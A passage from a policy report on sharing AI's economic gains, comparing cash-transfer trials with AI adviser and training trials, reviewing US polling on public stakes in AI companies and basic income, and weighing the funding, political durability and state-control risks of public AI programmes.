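| Payment to each adult | Number of businesses | Net revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $22.50 a month for 12 years | 14% higher | 52% higher |
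| $22.50 a month for two years | 5% higher, which could be chance | 27% higher |
| $500 lump sum | 20% higher | 65% higher |

The lump sum and the two-year payments are the easiest to compare because they had the same value. Villages that received lump sums averaged about 15 more businesses than the control villages' 73, while villages that received two-year payments averaged only about three more.

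Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A family that wants to open a shop needs a large sum for stock and premises before it can sell anything, and it can't easily borrow. In their simulation, the business costs $2,900 and the lump sum gives each family $3,000, both adjusted for Kenyan prices. Families with the lump sum invest immediately. Families with 12 years of income save up and invest later, because they will have many years to put more money into the business. Families with two years of income don't invest at all, because their payments would nearly have ended by the time they had saved enough. If the business costs half as much, all three groups invest immediately.

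These results support Huang and Manning's view that capital can do more than income, at least when the income is temporary. But a secure income also helped many people go into business. The 12-year payments produced nearly as much new business as the lump sums, and the difference could be chance. Many long-term recipients turned their income into capital through savings clubs, whose members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the pot. Recipients did not work less overall, but they shifted hours from wage work, mainly on farms, to working for themselves.

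Twelve years of payments were an expensive way to do so, totaling $3,240 for each adult, more than six times the lump sum. Andrew Zeitlin, a Georgetown University economist who was not involved in the study, told Michigan Public (2023) that the strong results from a much smaller sum pointed to the advantage of giving money all at once. However, the survey took place before most of the long-term money had arrived.

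The well-being results are harder to interpret. Depression fell in all three groups, but about half as much with the lump sum as with the 12-year payments, perhaps because lump-sum recipients had already invested their money and had nothing more to fall back on. However, the long-term recipients also reported a weaker sense of control over their lives than people in the control villages, which Banerjee and colleagues find puzzling. This is the Kenyan trial's best evidence for Huang and Manning's worry about dependence, but it is only one survey measure and carries little weight against all the new businesses.

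Owning a business also exposes people to its losses. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found that recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses during the pandemic, which coincided with the lean season before harvest. They still reported less hunger and depression than people who had received nothing. If they had been given only capital, they would have had no monthly payment when they lost that business income.

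The benefits of capital can also fade. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) describes a Ugandan programme that gave groups of young people one-time grants of about $375 a person. Recipients earned more than the control group for up to four years, but the control group had largely caught up by year nine. After 12 years, during the pandemic, the men who had received grants were earning 22% more. GiveDirectly interprets this as protection in a crisis. The charity raises money for cash transfers, so it has an interest in that interpretation, though it also reports the fading.

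### An AI adviser for small businesses

In 2023 researchers tested giving small business owners an AI adviser instead of money. They recruited 640 owners in Kenya, in trades such as food, farming and car washing, and gave half of them the adviser, which ran on GPT-4 and replied through WhatsApp. Four-fifths of the owners had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

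The published results, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, show no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the AI adviser, and those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15% better. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference seems to lie in which advice they followed. Suppose the adviser's suggestions for a struggling food stall include lower prices. An owner who knows her costs will skip that suggestion, but one who doesn't may follow it and start losing money on every meal.

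GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might request cost information before recommending a discount. These figures are therefore a poor guide to what an AI adviser would do today. Better advice could narrow the gap between strong and weak owners, or widen it if strong owners learn to use the new models sooner.

Studies of employees have mostly found the opposite pattern. *AI for social good*, Marsheck's review for the research network J-PAL, reports that a company AI platform helped below-average consultants at Boston Consulting Group the most, and that AI assistants helped inexperienced software developers more than experienced ones. In a non-randomized study of customer support agents in the Philippines and the United States, the least skilled agents improved most, and the quality of the most skilled agents' work fell slightly.

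The results probably differ because an employee has much less to decide. Her company has already found the customers, chosen the task and worked out where the tool fits, while a stall owner has to do all of that herself. AI may therefore reduce the differences between workers in the same company without helping a small business catch up with a large one. The company may also keep most of the profit from its employees' extra work.

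### Knowing where to use AI

*Mapping AI into Production*, a March 2026 working paper by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, reports a trial with 515 start-ups that aimed to grow fast. All were in the same three-month online accelerator, a training programme for new companies, according to Nielsen in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*. A randomly chosen group learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These firms found 44% more uses for AI than the control group, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

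Start-ups that all had access to AI did very differently depending on whether somebody had shown them where to use it. This suggests that a free public model won't be enough on its own. Running courses could help, and the information can't have cost much to provide compared with a data centre.

The average revenue gain is a poor guide to how most firms did, because the gains were largest among the top tenth. In an extreme case, ten firms each earn $10,000, and the information raises one firm's revenue to $100,000 but does nothing for the other nine. Average revenue would still be 1.9 times as high as before. The treated firms needed 39.5% less outside investment than the control group and did not need more workers. A programme like this could therefore create new competitors for large companies while doing little for people who need a job.

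Trials with more ordinary firms are encouraging but less conclusive. Marsheck describes continuing research in the Czech Republic, where profits grew at small and medium-sized businesses whose workers received AI training, compared with similar firms. On a Chinese e-commerce site, new sellers earned more if an AI tool used their sales data to choose training materials for them. But the comparison group received no training, so the AI's choice of materials may explain only part of the gain.

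In schools, AI might build the skills that struggling business owners lack. *AI RCTs Are Booming*, a 2026 review by the think tank Center for Global Development, describes an eight-week trial with more than 1,700 junior secondary maths pupils in Sierra Leone. Guided lessons with an AI tutor raised results by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a median pupil to about the 60th percentile. But these pupils had classrooms and the education ministry's support, and it is too early to know whether they will earn more as adults.

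### Skill, capital and customers

Together, the trials suggest that people need more than access to an AI tool before it raises their income. Lack of skill is the obstacle with the most evidence. In addition to the evidence from the start-ups and the Kenyan owners, IT-Online reports that many entrepreneurs in developing countries told the UN's trade and development agency they had a limited understanding of which problems AI could solve.

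The same pattern appears in a nationwide study, though it was not randomized. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses Chinese company registrations to compare places that had more people skilled in AI with places that had fewer. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the more skilled places saw a surge in small new firms, which accounted for 6% of all new firms in the country, while fewer large firms started there. The effect probably came partly from unofficial use of ChatGPT and from the Chinese models that followed. This is good evidence that AI can help small firms enter a market, but the benefit went to places that already had the skills.

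Capital matters more in some trades than in others. Cai and colleagues found the strongest effects among firms that needed less financing, and the start-ups in the accelerator used AI to get by with less investment. Someone who sells software or translations may need little beyond a laptop and a subscription. Someone who wants to open a shop still needs money for stock, which the Kenyan lump sum provided and a free public model would not.

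A business owner also needs customers. In the Kenyan cash trial, every adult in a village received money, so a new shop's neighbours had more to spend. Much of the growth was in retail, and households spent a larger share of their budgets in their own villages. If a government gave the same villagers an AI adviser but no cash, shopkeepers might manage their stock better, but their neighbours would be as poor as before. The adviser might still help shopkeepers find buyers elsewhere. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial of this idea in Kampala, where half the participating entrepreneurs received an AI model designed to help them understand their customers and stimulate demand.

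### Prices, competitors and a world with little paid work

A trial can make a tool look better for the economy than it is. Suppose an AI adviser helps one food stall win $100 of business a week, all of it from a stall in the control group. The researchers will measure a $200 gap between the two stalls, although total sales haven't changed. Giving every stall the adviser might leave them all with about the same sales as before, though customers could get better meals.

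A trial can also understate a tool's usefulness if the control group already has something similar. If an AI tool raises profits by 10% and half the control group uses a rival tool that works equally well, the measured gain will be only about 5%. CGD expects this problem to grow. It also calculates that the average AI trial is planned to last 11 months, long enough for more than three new generations of models.

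Cash trials are similarly limited in what they can show about prices and wages. The OpenResearch payments went to far too few people in any one place to change either. Wages rose in the Kenyan villages that received money, but Banerjee and colleagues could not measure consumer prices precisely enough to rule out a meaningful change. They cite another study in the same region, in which lump sums equal to about 15% of the local economy raised prices by only 0.1%. Those villages could bring in goods from the rest of Kenya and receive money from foreign donors, both of which would be harder for a whole country. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3 trillion a year, and none of the trials included the taxes needed to fund it.

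The payments in these trials also came from charities, which had promised them for a fixed period. Unlike Alaskans, recipients did not have to defend their income against a legislature that wanted to spend the money elsewhere. The trials therefore can't show whether people who live on public payments would lose political influence.

All the trials took place in economies where people could sell their labour. In the OpenResearch trial, 58% of participants had a job at the start, so most could treat the payment as a supplement and choose whether to work a little less. If AI had made their work nearly worthless, $1,000 a month would have been most of their income, and a small business might have had to compete with automated ones whose prices were too low for its owner to make a living. In the Kenyan villages, long-term payments began in 2018 and should continue until 2030, so researchers can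 learn more about how people live with a secure income. But recipients there can still find jobs, and their neighbours still buy from small shops.

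## Public opinion, budgets and the risk of state control

Unlike the charity that ran the Kenyan cash trial, a government has to get a programme through a legislature and then usually renew its funding every year, so even a policy that works well may never start or may end early. Shared resources have a political advantage over transfers only if voters prefer them, legislatures fund them more readily, or later governments find them harder to cancel.

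### How the question changes the answer

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports the most favorable poll for supporters of public ownership. In the survey of 1,690 American adults, conducted from 18 to 29 June 2026, 69% would make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. That included 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans.

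Verasight showed some randomly chosen respondents a version that named Bernie Sanders. In that group, support was 64% overall and 48% among Republicans. If each version went to half the sample, the five-point difference overall could be due to chance. The eleven-point difference among Republicans is more likely to be real, though it is based on fewer people.

Two weeks later, CNBC asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was appropriate for the federal government to own part of US-based companies. Only 19% said yes, 49% said no and 32% were undecided, as Emily Wilkins reports in *Los votantes desconfían de la propiedad del gobierno en empresas*. CNBC asked about "the federal government", while Verasight used the phrase "the American public". CNBC also asked about companies in general rather than AI companies, and didn't specify that the stock would be free. Because the two polls differed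 in all these ways at once, they can't show which difference mattered most.

The same voters can also reject government ownership in principle and accept a particular case of it. In August 2025, only 23% of voters said it was appropriate for the government to take significant ownership of a private company (Napolitan News Service, *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership*, 2025), but 43% favoured the Intel deal and 38% opposed it. The pollsters had described Intel as "financially troubled" and explained that the stock came in exchange for about $9 billion in grants (Napolitan News Service, *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters*, 2025). In another poll that month, 83% of Republicans favoured government stakes in companies and 51% of Democrats opposed them (The Washington Times, 2025). President Trump was then the idea's best-known supporter, so voters in both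 parties seem to care a good deal about who is buying the stakes.

Government-built AI polls well too. In October 2023, 73% of respondents supported a public option that would compete with big technology companies, and 81% supported a public cloud for AI researchers "instead of paying big tech for that service" (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 2023). The quoted wording gives people a reason to agree, and the Accelerator campaigns for the policy. In the survey for Fathom's *AI Governance*, only 36% called public AI infrastructure "very important", and questions about equal access and public investment came last in every ranking.

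The basic income polls that are easiest to compare predate ChatGPT, so opinion may have moved since. In a Gallup and Northeastern University poll published in 2018, 48% of Americans supported a basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Four-fifths of those supporters wanted the companies that benefit from AI to pay higher taxes to fund it, but fewer than half would pay higher taxes themselves. Pew found in 2020 that 45% favoured paying every adult citizen $1,000 a month. Taxing companies is more popular than paying everyone. In Pew's 2025 polling, about six in ten Americans wanted higher tax rates on large corporations, although the question did not mention AI.

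| Poll | What the question described | Support | By party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | Half of AI companies' stock to a fund the public owns | 69% | Democrats 82%, Republicans 59% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | The same, naming Bernie Sanders | 64% | Republicans 48% |
| CNBC, July 2026 | Federal ownership of part of US-based companies | 19% | Not reported |
| Napolitan News Service, August 2025 | 10% of Intel in exchange for grants | 43% | Not reported |
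| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, October 2023 | A public option to compete with big technology companies | 73% | Not reported |
| Gallup and Northeastern, 2018 | Basic income for workers displaced by AI | 48% | Democrats 65%, Republicans 28% |
| Pew, 2020 | $1,000 a month for every adult citizen | 45% | Democrats 66%, Republicans about 20% |

On these figures, a public share in AI has wider support than a basic income, and much more of it comes from Republicans. But that support could shrink once opponents call the public fund a government takeover. The polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) thinks voters want protection and fair rules. It concludes that they do not want the government "to run the industry or hand out checks", which counts against both a public share and a basic income.

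Respondents in other polls also put protection first. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers as AI develops, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But in CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two-thirds doubted that government policy would make sure people use AI appropriately. Many voters therefore want the state to act on AI but doubt that it will do so well.

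### Authorised programmes and funded ones

A law that creates a programme often provides no money for it. In the United States, the authorising law may specify how much Congress intends to spend, but Congress has to pass a separate appropriation to provide the money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, authorised about $17.8 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2026, but Congress appropriated $8.75 billion, slightly less than half.

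Congress funds NAIRR, the national research computing programme, but no permanent law supports it, so Congress could end it by leaving it out of a spending bill. NAIRR is still clearly more useful at present than CalCompute, its Californian counterpart, which has a law behind it but no money.

| Measure | Authority | Money | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | No permanent law | $30 million for fiscal 2026, plus $35 million over five years for operations | Running |
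| CalCompute | A 2025 state law that ordered a plan | None in the 2026 state budget | Planning |
| US sovereign wealth fund | A 2025 executive order | None | Stalled |
| US stakes in companies | Agencies' existing powers | $8.9 billion for Intel, the largest deal | 43 deals announced by October |
| Sanders AI fund | A Senate bill | None | Not passed |
| Trump Accounts | A 2025 federal law | $1,000 for each eligible child born from 2025 to 2028 | Running |
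| EU gigafactories | An EU plan | Public and private money, mostly still to come | Not built |
| IndiaAI Mission | Government approval in 2024 | About $1.25 billion over five years | Running |
| Canada Strong Fund | A government plan | C$25 billion promised | Public notes due in early 2027 |
| Canada's digital services tax | A 2024 law | First payments due in June 2025 | Abandoned |

The executive branch has moved fastest because it did not wait for a legislature. Trump ordered his officials to design a national wealth fund soon after he took office in 2025. As the Cato Institute recounts, the plan stalled, and the administration began taking stakes in individual companies instead. A later president could sell those stakes just as quickly.

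Europe's largest figures are the hardest to interpret. Cominassi and Bani describe InvestAI, a 2025 initiative to "mobilize" €200 billion. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of that when the European Commission announced it. In June 2026, the Commission proposed a package that includes a new chips act and a cloud and AI act, which will take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states approve them.

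None of the AI taxes described so far had become law by December 2026. The closest precedent, Canada's 3% tax on large digital companies' revenue, is discouraging. Canada passed it in 2024, then dropped it a day before the first payments were due because Trump had broken off trade talks over it. Britain faced similar pressure in 2025 and kept its own 2% tax. American states have given data centres tax breaks instead of imposing special taxes on them, though the Los Angeles Times reports that Ohio and Virginia have begun to reconsider their tax breaks.

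The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 didn't immediately change any of these laws or budgets, because the new Congress doesn't meet until January. Investors thought the results made restrictions on data centres more likely, but restrictions don't create a shared resource. Unfinished bills lapse when the old Congress ends, so supporters of NAIRR and of the Sanders fund will have to reintroduce theirs. Trump can veto any bill that Congress passes, and overriding him requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

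Cash transfers can disappear too, even when they have millions of beneficiaries, a protection that a computing centre lacks. In 2021 Congress raised the child tax credit and paid it monthly to families with about 60 million children, but it let the increase lapse at the end of the year. Child poverty, by the measure that counts such benefits, rose from 5.2% in 2021 to 12.4% in 2022, although other pandemic payments had also ended.

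Congress funded public broadcasting two years in advance so that politicians could not punish stations for their coverage. In July 2025, after Trump had accused the broadcasters of bias, Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved. Social Security, which is funded by a dedicated tax and needs no yearly vote, has lasted much better. How a programme is funded seems to matter more than whether it provides cash or a service. A public AI service with its own permanent revenue might outlast a cash benefit that needs a new vote every year, but none of the programmes in the table has such revenue.

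### Power over companies and power over citizens

Critics on the right doubt that public ownership would give the public control. In *Do You Trust the Government to Control AI?*, Brown, who writes for the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that control would pass to politicians and their appointees. She concedes that ordinary people don't control AI companies now, but argues that a government, unlike a company, can order the whole industry to build surveillance into its products or forbid everyone else to experiment. She also expects politicians to spend the fund's money on whatever they like, including wars.

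Her comparison is right about the difference in power, but a government doesn't need shares to use that power. China requires chatbots to reflect "core socialist values" without owning all the companies that make them. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral", which lets officials use government contracts to influence what models say. Public ownership also lets a government-appointed director make requests at private board meetings, whereas laws and contract rules are public and companies can challenge them in court.

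A state-run chatbot would make some abuses easier. If a woman asks it whether she must report a cash job to the benefits office, and the government stores the conversation, a later administration might let the benefits office search it. The police can already demand records from private companies, but they usually need a legal order, and the company may resist. The government could also change the chatbot's instructions to make it praise a policy or avoid discussing a scandal, and most users would never notice.

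Favouritism is the danger with the most evidence. Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign, but when they met he asked for a stake in the company instead, and Tan agreed, according to The Washington Times. The economist Daniel Mitchell, quoted in Rasmussen Reports' *Trump the Socialist*, thinks that even a 10% stake makes a company afraid to antagonise any administration. Trump said he was "a little concerned" about which president might hold the shares later. In one survey cited by the Cato Institute, a large majority of leading finance economists thought government stakes were bad for the companies.

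Supporters on the left start from the power that executives already have. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker (2026) ask whether the public will have any say in how a handful of companies remake work and public debate. They point out that governments across Europe and Asia own parts of large companies, and they credit such ownership with limiting how many jobs move abroad. They don't defend the way Trump acquired his stakes, which involved almost no public discussion. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, which a tax would not allow. People's Policy Project also makes an electoral case in *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026). It commissioned a poll in which far more Democratic voters supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it, and it urges a presidential candidate to campaign on the idea.

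One of Wilkins and Tucker's examples, Volkswagen, also shows how such ownership can fail. The German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the votes and two seats on the supervisory board, yet the company cheated on emissions tests for years. After the scandal broke in 2015, the state's premier sent Volkswagen a draft of his speech about it. He later said the company had only checked the facts and the legal risks. Even so, it is a bad sign when a public owner's representative asks the company to review his criticism of it.

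### When the regulator owns shares

Sanders and Schneier object that public ownership ties the public interest to company profits. The federal government's stake in Intel, for example, is worth $41 billion. The government would gain $4.1 billion if a new export rule or subsidy raised Intel's share price by 10%, and lose the same amount if a rule that helped a competitor lowered it by 10%.

Governments already profit from the companies they regulate, since the United States takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. Because the tax applies to Intel and its rivals alike, the Treasury has little reason to care which of them wins. Owning shares in only one of them gives it a reason to favor that company. A fund that owned the same fraction of every AI company wouldn't have that reason, but it would still gain from rules that kept out new competitors or discouraged free open models, so it would be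 poorly suited to protecting the competition that brings prices down.

The conflict can arise even when a state owns only small stakes in companies, as in Norway. Its wealth fund has ethical rules that can require it to sell shares in companies that contribute to serious harm. In November 2025 the Norwegian parliament suspended new exclusions while it reviewed the rules. The government had warned that they might force the fund to sell its shares in companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which make up a large part of its investments.

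A public model would not face pressure from a share price, but the government would have a conflict of interest because it would be regulating companies that compete with its own service. If the public model were losing users, officials might be tempted to write safety or privacy rules that only the public model could easily meet. A separate regulator with no responsibility for the service would reduce this risk.

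### How institutions could limit state control

The usual safeguard against state control is an independent board. The rules for choosing Sanders's commissioners would limit the president's influence over who joins, but would not necessarily protect members from being dismissed. In 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law let a president remove them only for misconduct or neglect. A board is safer if its members serve long terms that courts will enforce and its funding doesn't depend on officials it might offend.

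Non-voting shares would keep government appointees out of the boardroom, which meets part of Brown's objection. They would not meet Mitchell's, because a company would still worry about offending a government that regulates it, and the government would still profit from the company's success. They would also give up the public decision-making power that Sanders most wants and that, his team told the Los Angeles Times, the 50% figure was meant to provide.

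Several public providers are the best protection against political control of AI models' answers. After the Second World War, West Germany built its public broadcasting from regional stations so that no national government could take over all of them. A state university, a group of cities and a foreign public body could likewise each run a model, and a citizen who distrusted one could use another. Sanders and Schneier propose public models at either federal or state level, which would allow this. Building separate models costs more, as Europe's many language models show. Several providers could instead share one expensive model and each run it separately, with their own instructions and records, which would keep most of the protection.

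Open audits can detect some kinds of tampering. Anyone with the skills can examine Apertus's training data and test the published weights. But a government could run an untampered model with instructions to mislead users, so auditors would also need to check, more than once, the instructions, the records it keeps and any changes officials have requested.

Local or cooperative control would move decisions still further from the national government. A library cooperative, for example, could run an open model and delete conversations every night. There is some public interest in this. In Fathom's survey, 43% of people said community input in AI decisions was very important, a larger share than said so about government infrastructure. But a small cooperative would depend on others to train its models and rent it chips. Local control suits a public service much better than a shareholding, because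 a local body such as a library can do little with a tiny stake in OpenAI.

### Why some companies want public shareholders

Sam Altman privately pitched a government stake to administration officials before Sanders made his plan public, according to Fortune (2026). CNBC reported that the administration later discussed taking a stake in OpenAI when the company goes public. A company that gives up stock voluntarily must expect something in return, even if only goodwill.

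One likely benefit to owners of giving the government shares is protection from a larger levy. If they give away 5% of a company to avoid a 50% levy, the gift breaks even if it lowers the chance of that levy by ten percentage points. Another is gentler regulation, since strict rules would reduce the value of the government's shares. A third is help in a crisis, because ministers find it harder to let a company fail when the public owns part of it. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help finance its chips. She withdrew the remark within hours, and Altman said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres. The episode made critics more suspicious of later offers of stock.

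Much of the public is also suspicious of the rules AI companies propose. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought these rules were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were a genuine attempt to protect people.

Altman's record also gives a reason to think he is sincere. In a 2021 essay, long before the current backlash, he proposed taxing large companies 2.5% of their value every year, payable in shares, and distributing the proceeds to all adults. If the public kept the shares, it would own roughly a fifth of each company after ten years. The 5% he reportedly suggested in 2026 is much less generous.

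His motives matter less than the terms of the stake. When a company negotiates a stake with the officials who regulate it, they have an opening to trade stock for favours. They would have much less to trade if a law set the same terms for every large AI company and stated that the shares carry no promise of a rescue. Companies that want only to share their gains should not object to such a law.

### Countries without AI companies

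An American wealth fund would pay Americans. In an article summarised by Oxford's Environmental Change Institute, Francesco Fuso Nerini warns that windfall taxes and wealth funds tend to stop at national borders, while AI could take jobs in countries that have no AI companies to tax or own.

Those countries could buy foreign shares, as Norway does, but only if they have savings. The research group Windfall Trust, quoted in Financial Express' *Tech layoffs are surging*, notes that even a rich country's fund may have to choose between earning the best return for citizens and building up the national AI industry, because the best investment may be a foreign company. A poor country could also tax its residents' purchases of AI services. Kenya already charges value added tax on foreign digital services. But its own consumers and businesses bear much of that tax, so it doesn't bring in a large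 share of the companies' profits.

Rich countries could share what they collect with the world's poorest people. If the Sanders fund gave away a tenth of its $350 billion yearly payout, each American would lose about $100 a year. The roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day would each receive about $44, equal to two monthly payments in the Kenyan trial. Even that looks politically unlikely, since the United States closed its main foreign aid agency in 2025.

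Fuso Nerini suggests voluntary contributions from AI companies through existing development and climate funds. He also proposes a system that would pay people anywhere for useful work such as restoring an ecosystem or distributing food. AI tools and other participants would check the work, and AI profits or philanthropy could fund the payments. The payments would reach people whom a national dividend leaves out, but someone would still have to prevent false claims and persuade the companies to contribute.

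Published models are easier to share across borders than money. A clinic in Malawi can download Apertus without anyone in Switzerland voting to send it aid. But the clinic still has to pay to run the model, and it gets no share of the profits that AI companies earn from Malawi.
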